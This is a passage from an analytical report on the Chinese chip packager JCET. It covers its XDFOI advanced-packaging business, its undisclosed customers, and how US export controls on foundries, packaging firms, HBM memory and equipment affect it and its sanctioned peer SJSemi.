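JCET has still not named the international customers it had in 2023, and since then it has mostly listed applications, such as AI and cars. The list is some evidence of real customers, because JCET says it developed the process by validating customers' products. But "AI" could mean an accelerator with HBM, a network chip or a car processor, and JCET could truthfully list it after making only a few thousand packages.

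JCET is also developing co-packaged optics, which places the parts that turn electrical signals into light next to a switch or processor chip. Shanghai Securities News reports that this work relies on XDFOI, and Kaiyuan says customers have received and validated samples of JCET's optical engines. If the engines go into volume production, XDFOI sales could rise even if JCET doesn't package more accelerators.

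There is much less evidence that Chinese AI-chip designers use XDFOI. JCET's results announcements and briefings do not name Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren or Enflame as XDFOI customers. Brokerages often expect JCET to benefit as sales of Chinese accelerators grow, but they are forecasting for the whole industry, not reporting orders. JCET could still have such customers, since packaging companies rarely name their clients and a designer under US sanctions has good reason not to disclose its suppliers.

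In a December 2025 filing, JCET's board reviewed transactions with related parties, which are companies linked to JCET through owners or directors. They included CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the type of memory used in HBM), and a SMIC manufacturing subsidiary in Beijing. Both would be useful partners for a Chinese accelerator package, since CXMT makes memory and SMIC makes processors. However, JCET packages many ordinary memory and logic chips, so these transactions are not evidence that either company uses XDFOI.

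JCET says more about its foreign business but still names no customers. Shanghai Securities News reports that JCET's Korean factory is speeding up the introduction of high-end packaging for leading international chip manufacturers and AI customers. At the October briefing, board secretary Yuan Yan said the overseas plants were clearing out older work to make room for data-centre products, and that utilisation in Korea had risen steadily as new products arrived.

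The Korean subsidiary had about 150 times the revenue of JCET Microelectronics in the first half of 2025, so a modest shift in its products toward AI could add more revenue than the whole Jiangyin plant earns. AI demand could therefore greatly improve JCET's results even if Chinese accelerator designers got very little new packaging capacity.

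## What do US export controls allow and forbid?

US export controls put few direct limits on JCET. They mostly limit which chips it can get to package, especially advanced processor dies and HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology or tools, so it can regulate a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.

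### JCET is unlisted and SJSemi is not

BIS does not appear to have put JCET, its parent China Resources or any JCET subsidiary on the Entity List, which covers organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly affects defence contracts. The January 2025 edition included SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, but not JCET.

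SJSemi has been on the Entity List since December 2020. BIS added it together with SMIC, which had founded SJSemi with JCET six years earlier.

Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything that falls under US rules, even ordinary goods. A maker of die bonders, the machines that place chips in a package, can normally ship them to JCET without a licence but needs a licence to ship them to SJSemi. In its 2020 notice, BIS said it would presume denial only for goods uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm or below and would review everything else case by case. SJSemi could therefore still buy American packaging equipment, but with more delay and less certainty.

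Listing also discourages foreign customers. They may legally buy from a listed company, but they have to send it their chips and design data first, which can also require a licence. JCET has much more of this business to lose, since its overseas plants bring in more than half of its revenue. It therefore has good reason to be careful with sanctioned Chinese customers, which may be part of why SJSemi got so far ahead in domestic 2.5D packaging.

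In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities, but it suspended the rule for a year that November (BIS, 2025). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments.

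If the rule came back into force, it would cover any majority-owned subsidiary that SJSemi sets up to run a new factory. JCET would not be covered even if BIS also listed China Resources, because China Resources owns less than a quarter of the company.

### The 2025 rule on foundries and packaging

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts AI chips by their performance, but a foundry cannot always tell how powerful the finished product will be. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) describes how a customer could exploit this by ordering a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then paying a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the limits. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips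 with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled data-centre chip. The original rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **Designer:** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the designer qualifies for temporary authorisation.
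- **Foundry:** the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging company:** an OSAT that BIS has approved packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

The transistor limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027. Companies estimate the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million, so 30 billion transistors take up about 330 mm², well under half the area of the H100's processor die. The limit applies to the whole package, so dividing the design into chiplets doesn't avoid it.

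BIS approved 24 packaging companies in January 2025, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. JCET was not among them and cannot apply, because BIS excludes any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS says such companies could face pressure to give foundries false information. The exclusion also covers JCET's factories in Korea and Singapore.

The presumption has a limited effect on JCET's foreign customers. Qualcomm and MediaTek, for example, are approved designers, so it doesn't apply to a 4 nm phone chip from either, and JCET can package the chip without attesting to anything. Smaller foreign designers have a harder time. Most designers from Taiwan and allied countries could use the temporary authorisation until 13 April 2026, but since then it has lasted only 180 days from the date a company applies for full approval.

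An approved designer's AI accelerator is still a controlled chip if it exceeds the performance limits. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send such a chip to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever its factory is. The exception for private companies that manufacture controlled chips also excludes companies with a Chinese parent. The "AI customers" of JCET's Korean factory are therefore probably buying packages for less powerful processors, network chips or power components, unless BIS has granted undisclosed licences.

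### One chip, two foundries

Suppose a Chinese company designs a 7 nm AI processor, orders it from TSMC and wants JCET to package it with HBM. TSMC first has to check whether the designer is on the Entity List. Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of AI processors, have been on it since October 2023. Even if the designer isn't listed, TSMC has to presume the chip is controlled, because 7 nm is below the 16/14 nm threshold. The designer cannot get approval, because it is Chinese.

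Until November 2026, the designer could still have had the chip made by using a packager other than JCET. TSMC could have packaged the chip in Taiwan or sent it to an approved company such as ASE, as long as the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors and the chip's real performance was within the limits. If the designer chose JCET, TSMC needed a licence, even for a chip small enough to qualify with another packager.

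Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, attestations from foundries and approved packaging companies no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering through front companies there. These designers now need BIS's own approval, and BIS has approved none from mainland China.

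The change drew little attention at first because the rule is mostly about Chinese companies renting computing power in foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), does not mention packaging. BIS could still revise the rule, since it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

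The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story citing two unnamed people, reports that TSMC responded immediately by halting affected orders at 16 nm and below from customers without a US licence. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI-chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until then, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the rules.

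TSMC's guidance reportedly also restricts chips made on nodes older than 16/14 nm. Chinese designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, but only if they don't use HBM or need advanced packaging. If TSMC applies this strictly, a designer can't order several older dies in Taiwan and have JCET combine them with HBM in Jiangyin. The guidance also requires TSMC's staff to look into customers' packaging companies and shipping routes.

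Taiwan may soon align its export controls with the US foreign direct product rule. Its economics ministry plans to do so under a trade agreement with Washington, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*.

If SMIC makes the same chip, the wafers never leave China. US rules still legally apply, because SMIC uses American equipment and the 2025 rule covers transfers within a country as well as exports. In May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been made in breach of US controls, and that dealing in them could also be a violation. But wafers going from SMIC to JCET don't pass through customs, and a Chinese packaging company is unlikely to ask the US government for permission. The main risk for JCET is that BIS finds out and puts it on the Entity List.

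The table assumes that the designer is not on the Entity List and that the chip's real performance is within the limits.

| Foundry and date | ASE packages the chip | JCET packages the chip |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 31 January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | No licence below 30 billion transistors | Licence needed |
| TSMC, since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| SMIC | Unlikely in practice | US rules apply on paper but are hard to enforce |

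The designer's remaining problem is SMIC's capacity. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, so it makes 7 nm chips with older machines and more steps, which raises costs and the risk of defects.

### Where the memory would come from

Since December 2024, suppliers have needed a licence to ship HBM to China. BIS controls any stack with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack carries up to 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 120 mm², which is about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production.

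Chinese companies had built up large stocks of HBM before the rule took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei's stock would run out around the end of that year. It had also reported that intermediaries abroad were soldering HBM loosely into cheap packages so that buyers in China could remove and reuse it.

HBM can also enter China legally inside a finished processor, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then classifies the product by the processor's performance. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain processors bound for China. These processors are useful to companies that run AI models, but they arrive already packaged, so JCET gets no work from them.

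Chinese companies therefore need Chinese HBM to make accelerators in quantity. CXMT was aiming to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 processors would use HBM of its own design. The first version was due in early 2026 and would give each processor 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The second was due late that year and would provide 4 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H100 has about 3.4 and its Blackwell accelerators about 8, so the second version would be respectable if Huawei can make enough of it. Neither Huawei nor CXMT seems to have published figures for HBM output or yield, so it is difficult to estimate how many accelerators Chinese memory can support.

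BIS has tried to slow this work by requiring licences for equipment and many other goods going to factories that make "advanced" DRAM. In January 2025 it widened the definition of "advanced", raising the maximum cell size from 0.0019 to 0.0026 µm² and lowering the minimum density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS explained that the old figures came from a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some chips it had meant to cover. It also added any DRAM die with more than 3,000 TSVs to the definition, which makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid the controls by building HBM from older memory.

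### Most packaging tools remain available

US, Japanese and Dutch lithography controls concentrate on machines that can print features of about 45 nm or smaller. XDFOI's wires are 2 µm wide, more than forty times that size, so JCET can print them with equipment available from several countries, including China.

The other main steps use bonders, grinders, moulding presses and plating machines. Japan's Disco is an important supplier of grinders, Japan's Towa is an important supplier of moulding equipment, and the Dutch company Besi makes bonders. Japan's 2023 controls on 23 types of equipment and the Dutch controls mainly target wafer making, and do not appear to cover these companies' ordinary packaging machines. The United States also exempts assembly, testing and packaging from its restrictions on factories that produce advanced chips, as long as the work doesn't change the chip's technology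 level.

Manufacturers etch, line and fill TSVs with tools similar to those used to make chips, and some of these tools may need a licence, depending on their specifications. This makes the silicon-interposer version of XDFOI more exposed to controls than the RDL version, at least if JCET or its supplier has to buy new foreign equipment.

Many of the best insulating polymers, underfills and substrate films come from Japan. None of the three governments seems to restrict their sale to an unlisted Chinese packaging company. Supplies can still run short. SJSemi had a shortage of core materials, though it didn't attribute this to export controls.

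### Should Washington restrict packaging itself?

The first argument for doing so is that a packaging company can turn permitted dies into a forbidden product, a problem BIS described in 2025. Prominent people in the Chinese industry also expect packaging to make up for older chips. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that stacking chips and linking them in clusters could give results comparable to the most advanced systems. Later that year Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of China's semiconductor industry association, argued that 14 nm processors bonded directly to 18 nm memory could compete with Nvidia's 4 nm chips.

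Others think the main limits lie outside packaging. SemiAnalysis named HBM as the bottleneck for Huawei's accelerators in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June of that year that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a figure for production as a whole rather than for packaging. Joining two dies makes a more powerful product but uses two dies, so packaging alone cannot greatly increase the computing power China gets from each good die.

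Chiplet packaging can increase the amount of usable silicon from each wafer. Suppose a process leaves 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. The chance that an 800 mm² die has none is e^(−1.6), or about 20%. For a 200 mm² chiplet it is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If the manufacturer tests the chiplets and packages only the good ones, the same wafer yields more than three times as much usable silicon, before any losses in packaging. The real gain is smaller, because designers can switch off damaged parts of a large die and chiplets need extra area for their connections. Still, packaging affects how many usable chips a limited supply of wafers can produce, and if SMIC's defect rate is higher than TSMC's, SMIC has more to gain from chiplets.

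Better packaging from JCET cannot reduce the number of HBM stacks a processor needs. If a design requires six, JCET must obtain six, so restricting memory is more effective than restricting packaging. Restrictions on packaging tools would also be harder to enforce, because many companies make them and Chinese factories, some of which serve American customers, use the same machines for phone chips.

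Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. The controls were costing Nvidia sales, so he had a commercial interest in opposing them, but SJSemi's history gives his argument some support. Four years after BIS listed it, the company appears to have dominated 2.5D packaging in mainland China.

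The November 2026 rule will probably bring JCET and SJSemi more customers, because designers who lose access to TSMC have to turn to Chinese foundries and will usually have their chips packaged in China too. How much work those customers bring will depend on how many 7 nm wafers SMIC can spare for them and whether they can get the memory they need.
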